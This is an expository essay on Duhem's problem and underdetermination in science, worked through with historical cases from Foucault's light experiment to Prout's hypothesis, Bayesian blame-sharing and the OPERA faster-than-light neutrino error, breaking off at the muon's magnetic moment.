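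In 1905, the year before Duhem's book appeared, Einstein proposed that the energy of light comes in separate packets, or quanta. This explained how light knocks electrons out of metals, which was hard to explain if the energy was spread along a wave. Light quanta are particles of a kind, but water does not attract them and speed them up, so Foucault's result is no evidence against them. In *Le holisme de Duhem contre la thèse de Duhem-Quine*, Cabot (2021) takes up Hempel's observation that Foucault's experiment can falsify the particle hypothesis as part of Newton's theory but not as part of Einstein's.

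Physicists now describe light with a quantum theory in which it has features of both waves and particles, and they have given up the ether. The wave theorists of 1850 were right that light slows down in water, and about much else, but they mistakenly assumed that one of the two theories they knew had to be true.

### Duhem's "good sense"

Duhem imagined two physicists who face the same failed prediction. One protects the fundamental hypotheses by adding corrections and looking for sources of error, and the other replaces one of those hypotheses. Neither is being illogical, but Duhem did not conclude that physicists may believe whatever they like. We may still think that the second has abandoned a good theory when a small correction would have been enough, or that the first is defending a theory that should be given up. Duhem called the ability to judge this "good sense".

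Ariew (1984) explains in *The Duhem Thesis* that Duhem considered good sense part of reason but not part of logic. It resembles the intuition by which a mathematician recognises that an axiom is true. For years Biot had answered Augustin Fresnel's experiments supporting the wave theory by adding hypotheses to the particle theory. He could have done the same with Foucault's result without violating logic, but Duhem thought that by then doing so would have shown a lack of good sense.

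Good sense can also lead physicists to reject an assumption that everyone treats as beyond question. For centuries, people were certain that light travels in straight lines. Carpenters and surveyors even used light to check whether something was straight. When Francesco Grimaldi observed light spreading around obstacles, physicists could blame some source of error. Eventually they tired of doing so and rebuilt optics without the assumption.

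Duhem admitted that good sense, his answer to the problem, is vague. Both sides in a dispute usually claim to have it, and vanity makes physicists too lenient toward their own theories. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) offers a more definite answer. It separates the logical problem, which has no solution, from the problem scientists face in practice, where they have further information about the system they are testing. Biot knew about Fresnel's experiments as well as Foucault's, and together they made the particle hypothesis more likely to be at fault than Foucault's result alone would have. Some philosophers use probabilities to express how much more likely.

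Duhem also limited his thesis to physics. A physiologist who thinks that a certain nerve root controls movement can cut it and watch whether the limb still moves, and she should keep her theory out of her report. A physicist cannot keep theory out, because he needs it to adjust an instrument or interpret a reading. According to Ariew, Duhem meant this as an empirical claim about the stage physics had reached. He was arguing against Newton's belief that physicists could draw laws from observation one at a time.

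Duhem probably limited his argument to too few sciences. A physiologist who cuts a nerve root has to assume that she cut the right one and damaged nothing else. Duhem conceded that physiologists who use a thermometer rely on the physicist's theories, and most philosophers now think his argument applies to every science.

### Quine's web

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine took the argument much further in his 1951 essay *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. He attacked the idea that each meaningful statement has its own set of experiences that would confirm or refute it. He proposed instead that all our beliefs, from geography to mathematics, form a single fabric that touches experience only at its edges. When an experience conflicts with the fabric, we have to change some of our beliefs, but we have a lot of choice about which ones.

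Quine's example was the belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street. If you go there and see none, you could give up the belief, or you could decide that you are on the wrong street, that brick looks different from how you remembered it, or that you are hallucinating. Quine held that any statement could be "held true come what may" if we made drastic enough changes elsewhere, and he did not exempt logic from such changes. Some people had suggested making sense of quantum mechanics by dropping the law that every statement is either true or false, and Quine thought this was the same sort of change as any other revision of a theory.

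Quine did not think all these changes were equally sensible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, he thought people prefer simple theories and try to disturb as few of their central beliefs as possible. But he regarded these preferences as practical, and the principles behind them as part of the same fabric of beliefs.

Philosophers often speak of the "Duhem–Quine thesis", but Duhem and Quine differed in an important way. Duhem said that a failed prediction leaves it unclear which assumption is false. He did not say that a physicist who insists on keeping a particular hypothesis will always be able to reconcile it with the evidence. In his story of the two physicists, each may be content with his work *if* he succeeds in matching the experiments, and nothing guarantees that he will. Quine seemed to say that any belief, not just a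 physicist's, can always be reconciled with the evidence. Cabot even argues that Duhem's account allows scientists to falsify a hypothesis and Quine's does not.

### Four claims

People who cite Duhem and Quine may have any of four claims in mind:

- Nobody can test a hypothesis on its own.
- Whatever the evidence, somebody can save any hypothesis somehow.
- Whatever the evidence, somebody can save any hypothesis reasonably.
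- Every theory has rivals that fit all possible evidence equally well.

Scientists can almost never test a hypothesis on its own. Severo (2012), in *Confirmation Holism and Underdetermination in Quine's Thought*, gives the example of the hypothesis that most living plants produce oxygen in sunlight. Nothing observable follows from it without further assumptions about what oxygen is and how to detect it. Quine allowed exceptions for simple generalisations about what people can observe, such as "whenever there is smoke, there is fire". He had claimed that we can test only our beliefs as a whole against experience, but he later called this "needlessly strong" because a large enough portion of a science is sufficient for a test.

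The claim that any hypothesis can be saved somehow is true only if we count worthless rescues. In 1960 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that logic does not guarantee a good one. To save *H*, a scientist has to replace the old auxiliary assumptions with new ones that, together with *H*, imply what was actually observed. She can always do this by adopting the assumption

"If light consists of particles, it travels more slowly in water than in air."

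Together with *H*, this implies Foucault's result. But the same move would have worked if the greenish spot had been on the left, so it explains nothing. Grünbaum demanded a non-trivial rescue and argued that nobody had shown there must always be one. Quine replied in a letter that he found this persuasive, and that the thesis as he had used it was "probably trivial". He had needed it only to show that statements do not each have their own separate evidence. Ariew adds that Grünbaum was wrong to aim the argument at Duhem, who had never claimed that a rescue is always possible.

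Whether a hypothesis can always be reasonably saved matters most for science, because several sociologists of science have argued that if evidence cannot settle a dispute, social interests must. Laudan replied in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) that they had confused what is logically possible with what is reasonable. If Quine meant that people can cling to a belief against all the evidence, he was obviously right, but the point is unimportant. If he meant that doing so is always rational, he had to show that no rule of good reasoning ever favours one theory over another. Laudan found that Quine had examined only one rule, that scientists should reject a theory when an observation contradicts it. Some of Quine's ways of saving a hypothesis do not even preserve it. If we keep the sentence about brick houses on Elm Street by using "Elm Street" as a name for Oak Street, which has brick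 houses, we change what the sentence claims.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops Quine's answer to Laudan. Laudan relies on our rules of reasoning, but in Quine's view those rules are also beliefs that we could revise. Each new set of rules might then count as rational by its own standards. This makes it hard to refute Quine on neutral grounds, but it would not have helped a particle theorist in 1850, because rules lax enough to protect her hypothesis from any evidence would also protect the wave theory and give her no reason to prefer her own.

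So the claim is false as a general rule, although it is sometimes true of a particular hypothesis. Poincaré had a reasonable way to save Neumann's hypothesis from Wiener's plates. But light particles that are stuck for 44 per cent of their time in water would have needed independent evidence before anyone had reason to believe in them.

### Rivals that nobody has thought of

The last of the four claims is about the choice between whole theories, and philosophers have proved it in only a few cases. Bas van Fraassen's best-known example comes from Newton's mechanics. One theory says the universe as a whole is at rest, and another says it is drifting north at a constant speed. Both make the same predictions, so no evidence could favour either. But a physicist can leave out the claim about drifting without losing any predictions.

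Other examples are even easier to construct. For any theory, we can propose the rival that everything observable happens as the theory predicts, but the theory is false. This gives us no more reason to doubt physics than to doubt that there are chairs. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin also warned that two theories that make the same predictions today may make different ones later, since scientists acquire new instruments and auxiliary assumptions.

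Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks scientists have a more realistic worry. A rival theory that they have not yet thought of may fit the evidence they have now, even if it would not fit all possible evidence. He argues from history that this has happened repeatedly. When Aristotle's account of motion was dominant, the available evidence also supported Descartes's, which nobody had yet conceived. The same was later true of Newton's account and then of Einstein's. Stanford infers that our best theories probably have such rivals too.

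Light fits Stanford's pattern, since the physicists who watched Foucault's spots had never heard of quantum theory, let alone rejected it. Philip Kitcher replies to arguments from possible rivals that he will take a rival seriously when someone produces one. That is sensible advice about what to work on, but it doesn't show that there are no other rivals. Stanford concedes that history gives only fallible evidence. Scientists who missed a better theory could also still have learned something, because any later theory of light has to explain why the greenish spot is on the right.

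### Three ways to copy DNA

If logic can't answer either of Duhem's arguments, how can a single experiment persuade anyone? Marcel Weber (a philosopher of biology, not the physicist who used aluminium bars) points out in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments* (2009) that Duhem allowed only deductive reasoning, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. Weber thinks an experiment can still give strong evidence for one hypothesis over its rivals. His example is the Meselson–Stahl experiment on DNA replication, often called the most beautiful experiment in biology.

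In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA consists of two strands wound round each other. They suggested that a cell copies the molecule by separating the strands and building a new partner for each. Biologists call this semi-conservative replication. Max Delbrück doubted that the strands could untwist fast enough and suggested instead that old and new material end up mixed along both strands. Gunther Stent suggested that the old molecule stays whole while the cell makes an entirely new one.

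Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl tested these ideas in 1957. They grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, so that all their DNA was heavy, and then moved them to ordinary nitrogen. At intervals they took samples and spun the DNA for many hours in a dense salt solution, where molecules of different density settle at different levels and form visible bands. The three hypotheses imply different bands:

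| How cells copy DNA | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| One old strand, one new (Watson and Crick) | All intermediate | Half intermediate, half light |
| Old molecule stays whole (Stent) | Half heavy, half light | One quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| Old and new mixed (Delbrück) | All intermediate | All between intermediate and light |

Meselson and Stahl saw an intermediate band after one generation, and an intermediate and a light band after two. Of the three hypotheses, only Watson and Crick's fit these results.

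Duhem's first argument still applies, because Meselson and Stahl had assumed that each band consisted of single DNA molecules. Suppose Stent was right, but each new light molecule stuck end to end to the old heavy one. The joined pair would have intermediate density. In the next generation the pair would stay intact and its copy would be entirely light, which matches what they saw. They could not rule this out in 1957, and in print they claimed only to have shown how the old nitrogen was distributed. In private Meselson was bolder, and wrote in a comic verse to Watson that the result vindicated Watson unless it was "a diabolical camouflage".

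Weber uses inference to the best explanation to argue that the experiment was strong evidence for Watson and Crick's hypothesis even then. Their hypothesis, together with what Meselson and Stahl did to the bacteria, is enough to explain the bands. Stent's hypothesis needs an extra process to stick the molecules together, and nobody knew why that would happen. Weber thinks the bands supported Watson and Crick's hypothesis and the assumption about single molecules at the same time, so nobody had to establish the assumption first.

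He seems right that scientists can have good evidence before they have checked everything. But the argument works only against rivals that someone has proposed, and the best of three explanations might still be false. He also gives too little credit to a later experiment. About five years afterward, Ron Rolfe, a student of Meselson's, used sound waves to break the DNA into shorter pieces. If heavy and light molecules had been joined end to end, many of the pieces should have been purely heavy or purely light, but the density did not change.

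Weber notes that a determined opponent could have claimed that the molecules were joined by chemical links too strong for the sound waves to break. He uses this against Mayo's account of severe tests, arguing that if researchers must rule out every possible error, "the jury is never really in". Mayo could answer that a test needs only to make an error improbable. Rolfe's experiment did this for the error that worried Meselson and Stahl by testing the auxiliary assumption separately. Particle theorists could also have tried this with their own assumptions about water.

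*Crucial Experiments* (2026) proposes that philosophers stop requiring a crucial experiment to be decisive. Under its definition, a crucial experiment must test two or more rival hypotheses and, if it succeeds, confirm one and refute the others. It need not eliminate every possible rival or produce a verdict that can never be revised. Foucault's experiment meets this definition because it gave physicists a good reason to prefer the wave theory to the particle theory that Biot had defended, though not to prefer it to theories that nobody had yet proposed.

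## Uranus, Mercury and chlorine: deciding which assumption to blame

Duhem relied on good sense to decide which assumption to give up after a failed prediction. Nineteenth-century astronomers faced this decision twice with Newton's mechanics and made the same choice both times, but it worked only the first time.

Uranus kept straying from the path astronomers had calculated for it. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France questioned the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets, though they could have concluded instead that Newton's law of gravity was wrong. Each worked out where an eighth planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had given them.

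Mercury's orbit was a problem too. It is an ellipse that slowly turns, partly because the other planets pull on Mercury. After astronomers had allowed for those pulls, it still turned about 43 arcseconds a century too much, an excess that would take about three million years to add up to one full turn. In 1859 Le Verrier again suggested unseen matter, this time between Mercury and the Sun, and the supposed planet came to be called Vulcan. A few people thought they had seen it, but nobody could confirm this. In 1915 Einstein accounted for the 43 arcseconds without adding a planet, using general relativity, the theory that the eclipse expeditions tested four years later.

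Before anyone looked for Vulcan, little distinguished the case of Mercury from that of Uranus. Both times, astronomers kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, and the discovery of Neptune made a second one seem more likely. Le Verrier presumably had as much good sense when he proposed Vulcan in 1859 as when he predicted Neptune in 1846. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this pair of cases to argue that good sense gives us very little help with Duhem's problem.

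Astronomers could distinguish the Uranus and Mercury cases before 1915, because they could test the assumption of an unseen planet separately. Vulcan should sometimes have crossed the face of the Sun and been visible during total eclipses. As searches failed, astronomers had good reason to stop believing in it. But the failed searches didn't show that Newton was wrong, since something else might have been disturbing Mercury.

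### Lakatos on repairs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a repair by what it leads to. He thought scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of claims they have decided to protect and a surrounding belt of auxiliary assumptions they change when a prediction fails. A change is progressive if it predicts something new and someone then finds it. If scientists keep making changes that only explain away failures, the programme is degenerating.

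By this standard, Neptune was a success for Newton's programme. Vulcan was also a new prediction, but it failed. Psychologists often regard people's readiness to rescue their beliefs as a flaw in reasoning, but Gershman (2019) cites Neptune as a case where a rescue led to a discovery. Lakatos's standard explains why we admire that rescue but need not admire every one.

In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, an essay on whether AI systems can learn to do research, Dwarkesh imagines how a loyal Newtonian might respond when nobody can find a planet she predicted. The planet may be too small to see, so she builds a bigger telescope. If that fails, perhaps a cloud of dust is hiding the planet, or a magnetic field is upsetting the instruments. Finding any of these would have been a triumph for Newton's theory. None of these steps is unreasonable when she takes it, and only decades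 later can we say whether she was making discoveries or just patching up a theory, which is less helpful to someone who has to decide what to do next.

This objection is right that Lakatos's standard can't forecast whether a programme will succeed. He set no time limit for abandoning a programme, and could hardly have set one, because a programme that has produced nothing for thirty years may still produce something next year. But his standard can describe how a dispute stands at a given date. In 1900 an astronomer could say that positing an unseen planet had worked for Uranus and had so far achieved nothing for Mercury. That would have been a good reason for some astronomers to look for a different explanation, even if not for all of them to stop looking for Vulcan.

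More seriously, a progressive repair doesn't show that the hard core is true. Newton's theory led astronomers to Neptune even though it is, strictly speaking, false. According to Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, Lakatos conceded that scientists can defend any hard core progressively. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Lakatos and Feyerabend both attributed much of the difference between successful and unsuccessful programmes to the talent, resolve and resources of the people working on them. If so, finding Neptune was good evidence that there were more than seven planets, but weaker evidence for the law of gravity.

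### Prout corrects a measurement

Other philosophers have tried to use probabilities to say how much blame each assumption deserves at the time. One of their favourite examples comes from chemistry. In 1815 the English physician William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, perhaps because all the other elements are built from hydrogen.

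Chlorine didn't seem to fit. Prout worked from the densities of gases, on a scale where air is 1 and hydrogen is 0.0694. Humphry Davy had measured the density of muriatic acid gas, now called hydrogen chloride, as 1.278. One volume of hydrogen and one of chlorine make two volumes of this gas, so the density of chlorine should be

2 × 1.278 − 0.0694 = 2.4866,

which is 35.83 times that of hydrogen.

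Prout decided that Davy's figure was too low. According to Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated edition of his paper, he had already corrected similar measurements of oxygen and nitrogen. He assumed that Davy's figure was wrong in the same proportion, though he admitted that this was "not rigidly accurate", and raised it to 1.2845. This gave chlorine a density of 2.5, or 36 times that of hydrogen.

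Prout was entitled to doubt the 35.83. *Prout's hypothesis*, a set of student exercises from Le Moyne College, estimates that the uncertainty in his figure for chlorine was about half the density of hydrogen. That was too large to tell whether the true value was a whole multiple of hydrogen's density, so the corrected figure was hardly evidence that it was.

### Sharing the blame by calculation

Bayesians hold that a reasonable person's confidence in each hypothesis can be expressed as a probability, which she should revise in light of evidence using Bayes's theorem. Jon Dorling applied the theorem to Duhem's problem in 1979, and Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied it to Prout's hypothesis in 1989.

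Let *H* be Prout's hypothesis, *A* the assumption that the measurements are accurate enough to show whether a weight is a whole number, and *E* the result of 35.83 for chlorine. Suppose a chemist's prior probabilities, before she sees *E*, are P(*H*) = 0.9 and P(*A*) = 0.6, so she is very confident of *H* and slightly confident of *A*. Suppose also that *H* and *A* are independent, so learning whether one is true would not change her confidence in the other. She can then multiply to find the probability of each combination of *H* and *A* being true or false.

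She also needs the likelihood of *E*, which is how probable the result would be if a given combination were true. If *H* and *A* are both true, *E* is impossible. If *H* is false, the weight could lie anywhere between two whole numbers, so she gives this reading a probability of 0.01. If *H* is true and the measurements are poor, she expects readings scattered around 36. That makes a reading close to 36, such as 35.83, rather more likely, so she gives it 0.02.

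| Combination | Prior probability | Likelihood of *E* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* true, *A* true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| *H* true, *A* false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 |
| *H* false, *A* true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| *H* false, *A* false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

The products add up to 0.0082, which is the overall probability of *E*. According to Bayes's theorem, the new probability of each combination is its product divided by this total. *H* is true in the first two rows, and *A* is true in the first and third, so

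P(*H* | *E*) = (0 + 0.0072)/0.0082 ≈ 0.878

P(*A* | *E*) = (0 + 0.0006)/0.0082 ≈ 0.073.

*The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter, reports that Howson and Urbach obtained these values. From logic alone, the chemist could conclude only that *H* and *A* were not both true. Now her confidence in the measurements has fallen sharply, while her confidence in Prout's hypothesis has hardly changed.

Other chemists could start with different probabilities and use the same likelihoods:

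| P(*H*) before | P(*A*) before | P(*H*) after | P(*A*) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

Howson and Urbach gave the second row to show that their conclusion does not depend on the exact numbers. In the third row, the chemist ends up thinking that each assumption is more likely false than true, though the probability of *A* has still fallen more. In the last row, someone who is undecided about Prout's hypothesis but trusts her balance puts most of the blame on the hypothesis. The rule therefore shows that people can divide blame unevenly and still be consistent, but neither the rule nor the chlorine measurement determines which row they should start from.

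Bayesians often answer that the starting probabilities matter less as evidence comes in. To see how far this is true here, compare the probability of *E* if *H* is true, which is 0.02 × (1 − P(*A*)), with its probability if *H* is false, which is 0.01. Each result of this kind therefore multiplies the odds on *H* by

2 × (1 − P(*A*)).

With P(*A*) = 0.6 the factor is 0.8. A chemist who began with odds of 9 to 1 on Prout would be down to about even odds after ten such results for different elements, if the reliability of each measurement was independent of the others. With P(*A*) = 0.5 the factor is 1, and no number of fractional weights would change her mind. If she thinks the measurements are more likely bad than good, each such result makes her more confident of Prout. Chemists who disagree about P(*A*) can't settle their dispute over Prout by collecting more results of the same sort, and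 would have to find out how good the measurements were.

### The importance of rival theories

Dorling's own example was the Moon, which seemed to be slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated from Newton's theory that it should speed up by about the observed amount, and astronomers celebrated. Then Adams, who had also predicted Neptune, found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the agreement disappeared. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and blamed the assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's rotation were too small to matter.

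Dorling argued that it was rational to count a success for Newton's theory and ignore a failure, although this looks like favouritism. He gave the theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption about friction 0.6. The apparent success would have raised the theory's probability to 0.996. The failure lowered it only to about 0.897, while the assumption's probability fell to 0.003.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, explains that the theory's high starting probability was not the main reason for this. If the theory starts at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.067. What protected Newton was that his serious rivals could not explain the Moon's motion either. Let *r* be the fraction of the rivals' total probability that belongs to theories that would explain the result without giving up the auxiliary assumption. Then

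new odds on theory = old odds on theory / (1 + *r* × odds on assumption).

For the Moon, Dorling took *r* to be 1/50. The odds were 9 to 1 on Newton's theory and 1.5 to 1 on the assumption, so the new odds on Newton's theory were 9/(1 + 1.5/50) = 9/1.03, or about 8.7 to 1, a probability of 0.897.

The formula also helps with Mercury. Suppose that after years of searching, an astronomer is 95 per cent sure there is no unseen matter near the Sun, so the odds on this assumption are 19. She still gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.9. If only a fiftieth of the rivals' probability belongs to theories that explain the 43 arcseconds, the odds on Newton's theory fall to 9/1.38 and its probability to 0.87. If nearly all of it belongs to general relativity, which explains them, *r* is about 1, and the odds fall to 9/20 and the probability to 0.31. Mercury's motion is the same in both calculations,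 but the probability of Newton's theory falls further in the second because someone has thought of a better theory.

This is probably why nobody could tell the two planets' cases apart in advance. In 1846 and 1859 Newton's theory had no good rival, so under the rule, scientists would have blamed an auxiliary assumption both times. Even for Mercury, that was the best bet given what people knew. Dorling contrasts such cases with Marx's prediction that workers would become poorer under capitalism. Other theories of society already predicted that living standards would rise, so when they did, Marx's theory should have taken most of the blame.

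Even general relativity's success with Mercury did not settle the matter. The physicist Robert Dicke, who supported a rival theory of gravity, expected a figure about 5 arcseconds different. He argued that 43 arcseconds was a small remainder from a long calculation, and that astronomers would surely revise it by several arcseconds, as they had revised many such numbers before. If so, general relativity agreed suspiciously well with the current figure. Dorling considers this reasoning sound, although laser measurements of the Moon's distance later counted against Dicke's theory.

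### Where the numbers come from

Mayo thinks the Bayesians have described Duhem's problem in new terms without solving it. If we swap the theory and the assumption throughout Dorling's example, in the likelihoods as well as the starting probabilities, we blame the theory instead. To choose between the two versions, we have to know which probabilities are justified, and that is very close to Duhem's original question. The philosopher John Earman, who is sympathetic to Bayesian methods, agrees that they don't solve the problem but finds their description of it illuminating.

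Mayo also objects to the figure of 0.003. The astronomers had only weak evidence about tidal friction, so they could not rule out a mistake in their assumption about it. That was a reason not to blame Newton's theory, but it did not show that the assumption was mistaken. Mayo would want a severe test of friction's effect before blaming it, and until then she would leave the question open, which the Bayesian rule never does. She seems right about how scientists should report such a case. But someone deciding where to point a telescope has to act on a guess before the test is done, and may find the probabilities useful for that.

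Prout's case shows how hard it is to justify prior probabilities. Howson and Urbach gave his hypothesis 0.9 because British chemists such as Thomas Thomson believed in it. Continental chemists were more doubtful, and by the middle of the century the Belgian Jean Stas had decided that it was an illusion. *The Duhem Problem* criticizes Howson and Urbach for knowing Stas's opinion and not lowering their figure. It also points out that chemists first took Prout's idea seriously because so many measured weights were close to whole numbers. Measurements too poor to count against the hypothesis would also have been too poor to support it. In Bayesian terms, *H* and *A* were not independent, so a chemist who came to doubt the measurements should also have become less confident in Prout's hypothesis.

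Michael Strevens, in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001), argued that the standard solution begs the question against people who think that the problem has none. He tried to isolate the damage that *E* does simply by refuting the combination of *H* and *A*. On his version, the chemist learns only that they are not both true. She crosses out the first row of the table, ignores the likelihoods, and divides the remaining prior probabilities by their total, 0.46:

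P(*H* | not both) = 0.36/0.46 ≈ 0.78

P(*A* | not both) = 0.06/0.46 ≈ 0.13.

Prout's hypothesis is still probable after the failed prediction. But if *H* starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.29, while *A* falls only to 0.43. In Strevens's version, as long as *H* and *A* are independent, whichever was more probable before a failed prediction is always more probable after it, and the failure never raises the probability of *H*. This version also requires fewer guesses because it doesn't use the likelihoods.

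In 2005 Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied that Strevens's simplification was much stronger than it appeared and left out too much of the problem. The chlorine figure supports them. Because 35.83 is close to 36, it shows more than that *H* and *A* can't both be true. Taking this into account reverses the verdict for the chemist who starts at 0.5, leaving *H* ahead of *A* by 0.44 to 0.33. Strevens defended his simplification in a reply. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two approaches, favors Dorling's. The choice seems to depend on whether the details of a result tell us more than that the prediction failed, as they did for chlorine.

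### Isotopes

Later measurements removed even that advantage. As chemists improved their methods, their value for chlorine's atomic weight settled near 35.5, about as far from a whole number as possible, and then at 35.46. Some of Prout's followers suggested that the basic unit was half a hydrogen atom, or a smaller fraction, but the more precise figures didn't fit simple fractions either. Others said that the chlorine must be impure, though no chemical reaction could remove the impurity. Merz (1906), a historian of nineteenth-century thought, wrote that chemists had repeatedly abandoned and revived Prout's hypothesis and could now hardly maintain it.

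Within a decade, physicists and chemists had discovered isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. About three-quarters of natural chlorine atoms weigh close to 35 units and the rest close to 37, which gives an average of 35.45. According to the Linda Hall Library, the discovery removed many of the difficulties with Prout's idea. His followers had been right to suspect a mixture, but they couldn't purify it because isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Stas's measurement of the average weight was also accurate.

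Prout's rule is still not exact. On the scale that puts the two kinds of chlorine near 35 and 37, a hydrogen atom weighs about 1.008, because the particles in a larger nucleus weigh slightly less together than they would apart. But heavier atoms contain whole numbers of a few common parts, which is close to what he had in mind. The main mistake was the assumption, left out of the calculation, that all atoms of an element have the same weight. Prout was nearly right and the measurements were good, but the Bayesian table gives that combination a probability of zero.

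## Fast neutrinos and the muon: two recent clashes between prediction and measurement

Chemists took about a century to learn which assumption had spoiled Prout's prediction about chlorine, but physicists can be much quicker when the mistake is in their own equipment. In September 2011, physicists at Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. By the following February, they had traced most of the effect to a badly connected cable. Another clash, over the magnetism of the muon, a particle, lasted about twenty years until physicists replaced part of the prediction in 2025. They still don't know what was wrong with the part they replaced.

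### Neutrinos that arrived too early

The neutrinos came from CERN, near Geneva, and travelled 730 km through rock, which hardly affects them. Physicists had built the OPERA detector at Gran Sasso to watch neutrinos change from one type to another, but they could also time the journey. Light would need about 2.44 milliseconds. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, first reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than that, a lead of about 18 metres. They estimated a random error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4, which combine to

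√(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1 nanoseconds.

The neutrinos' lead was six times the estimated error. If that estimate was correct, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about twice in a billion tries.

Most physicists suspected a mistake, because relativity doesn't allow a particle with mass to reach the speed of light. They also had contrary evidence from a supernova in 1987, whose neutrinos had travelled within two parts in a billion of the speed of light, while OPERA's seemed to exceed it by 25 parts in a million. The supernova's neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, which could have explained the discrepancy if only energetic neutrinos outrun light, but the OPERA team looked for an effect of energy in their own data and found none.

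Some critics suspected the statistics. *A conceptual issue on the statistical determination of the neutrino velocity* (2011) is one example. CERN made the neutrinos from pulses of protons that lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, and nobody could tell when during a pulse a particular neutrino had set out, so the physicists had compared the shape of the pulses with the arrival times of some 16,000 neutrinos. To check this method, CERN sent special pulses in October and November 2011, each only 3 nanoseconds long. OPERA's main timing detector caught just 20 usable neutrinos, but the physicists could match each one to its pulse. The neutrinos still seemed to be about 60 nanoseconds early, so the statistics had not caused the discrepancy. But the test used the same clocks as the original measurement, so it could not rule out an error in them.

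### The cable and the clock

A GPS receiver on the surface set OPERA's underground clock by sending it a pulse of light every millisecond through 8.3 km of optical fibre. The physicists had to correct for the roughly 41,000 nanoseconds each pulse took to arrive. If the pulses took longer than they thought, the underground clock would be behind, and every neutrino would appear to arrive earlier than it did.

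They had measured this delay in 2006 with a second fibre. Let *t*₁ be the delay along the usual path and *t*₂ the delay along the second fibre. They first sent a signal down both and measured the difference underground, *t*₁ − *t*₂. Then they sent a signal down the usual path and back up the second fibre, which took *t*₁ + *t*₂. Half the sum of the two results is *t*₁. In 2007 they carried a portable atomic clock between the two ends and got the same answer. In December 2011 they repeated the measurement with the second fibre:

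| When | Delay (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 40,995.5 |
| December 2011 onwards, before repair | 41,068.6 |
| After repair | 40,994.1 |

By mid-February the OPERA team had traced the 73-nanosecond increase in the delay to a poorly connected optical cable. Less light reached the receiver at the clock, so its electrical signal took longer to rise to the level that registered a pulse. When the team connected the cable properly, the delay returned to its old value.

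They also found that the underground clock gained 124 nanoseconds every second. It corrected itself every 0.6 seconds, but between corrections it could make a neutrino seem up to 74 nanoseconds late. This error had partly offset the cable's effect. After they corrected both faults and removed some events that might have been noise, the neutrinos were 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a random error of 7.4 and a systematic error of about 8. That is consistent with the speed of light.

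None of these checks depended on neutrinos obeying relativity. The physicists timed light in a fibre, reconnected a cable and compared one clock with another. Even if relativity had been wrong by 25 parts in a million about the light in the fibre, the delay would have changed by only one nanosecond.

They still had to show that the cable had been loose while they were timing the neutrinos, and for this they used muons from cosmic rays. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, found 306 muons that had passed through OPERA and then through LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. The time between the two signals changed by 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and changed back in December 2011. The physicists had to assume only that muons took as long to cover 160 metres in 2010 as in 2007, so they did not need to know how fast muons travel.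 LVD's three clocks had stayed in step, which showed that its timing had been steady. All the neutrino data came from the period when OPERA's clock was running late.

A third detector at Gran Sasso, ICARUS, timed neutrinos from the same beam. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, found no sign that they were faster than light. Any mistake about when the neutrinos left CERN would have affected ICARUS too, so this was further evidence that the fault lay in OPERA. In a second paper, Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2012) timed neutrinos from a new set of short pulses and also found a speed consistent with that of light.

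The checks settled this dispute about as clearly as anyone could ask. A physicist who believed in faster-than-light neutrinos could have repeated every one and would have had to accept the results. But theory did influence how hard people looked for a fault. If neutrinos had really been 60 nanoseconds slow, the faults would have made them appear to be on time, and perhaps nobody would have checked the cable again. Einstein and de Haas stopped looking for errors too early because their result matched the one they expected from theory.

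In *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up*, the physicist Antonino Zichichi (2012) urges experimenters to be more careful the more interesting their result is, but this does not solve the problem. His own group had once detected too many muons while looking towards the centre of the Galaxy. Instead of announcing a discovery, they kept investigating and learned that the mountain blocked fewer muons in that direction. (Physicists later used these muons to date OPERA's fault.) His advice prevents false discoveries, but experimenters who take extra care only with interesting results can miss an error that makes a result look ordinary.

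### What physicists measure about the muon

The muon is a short-lived relative of the electron, about 207 times as heavy. It acts like a tiny magnet, whose strength physicists describe with a number, *g*. In the simplest quantum theory *g* is exactly 2, but a muon is always emitting and reabsorbing other particles, and this makes *g* slightly larger. Physicists study the excess,

*a* = (*g* − 2)/2,

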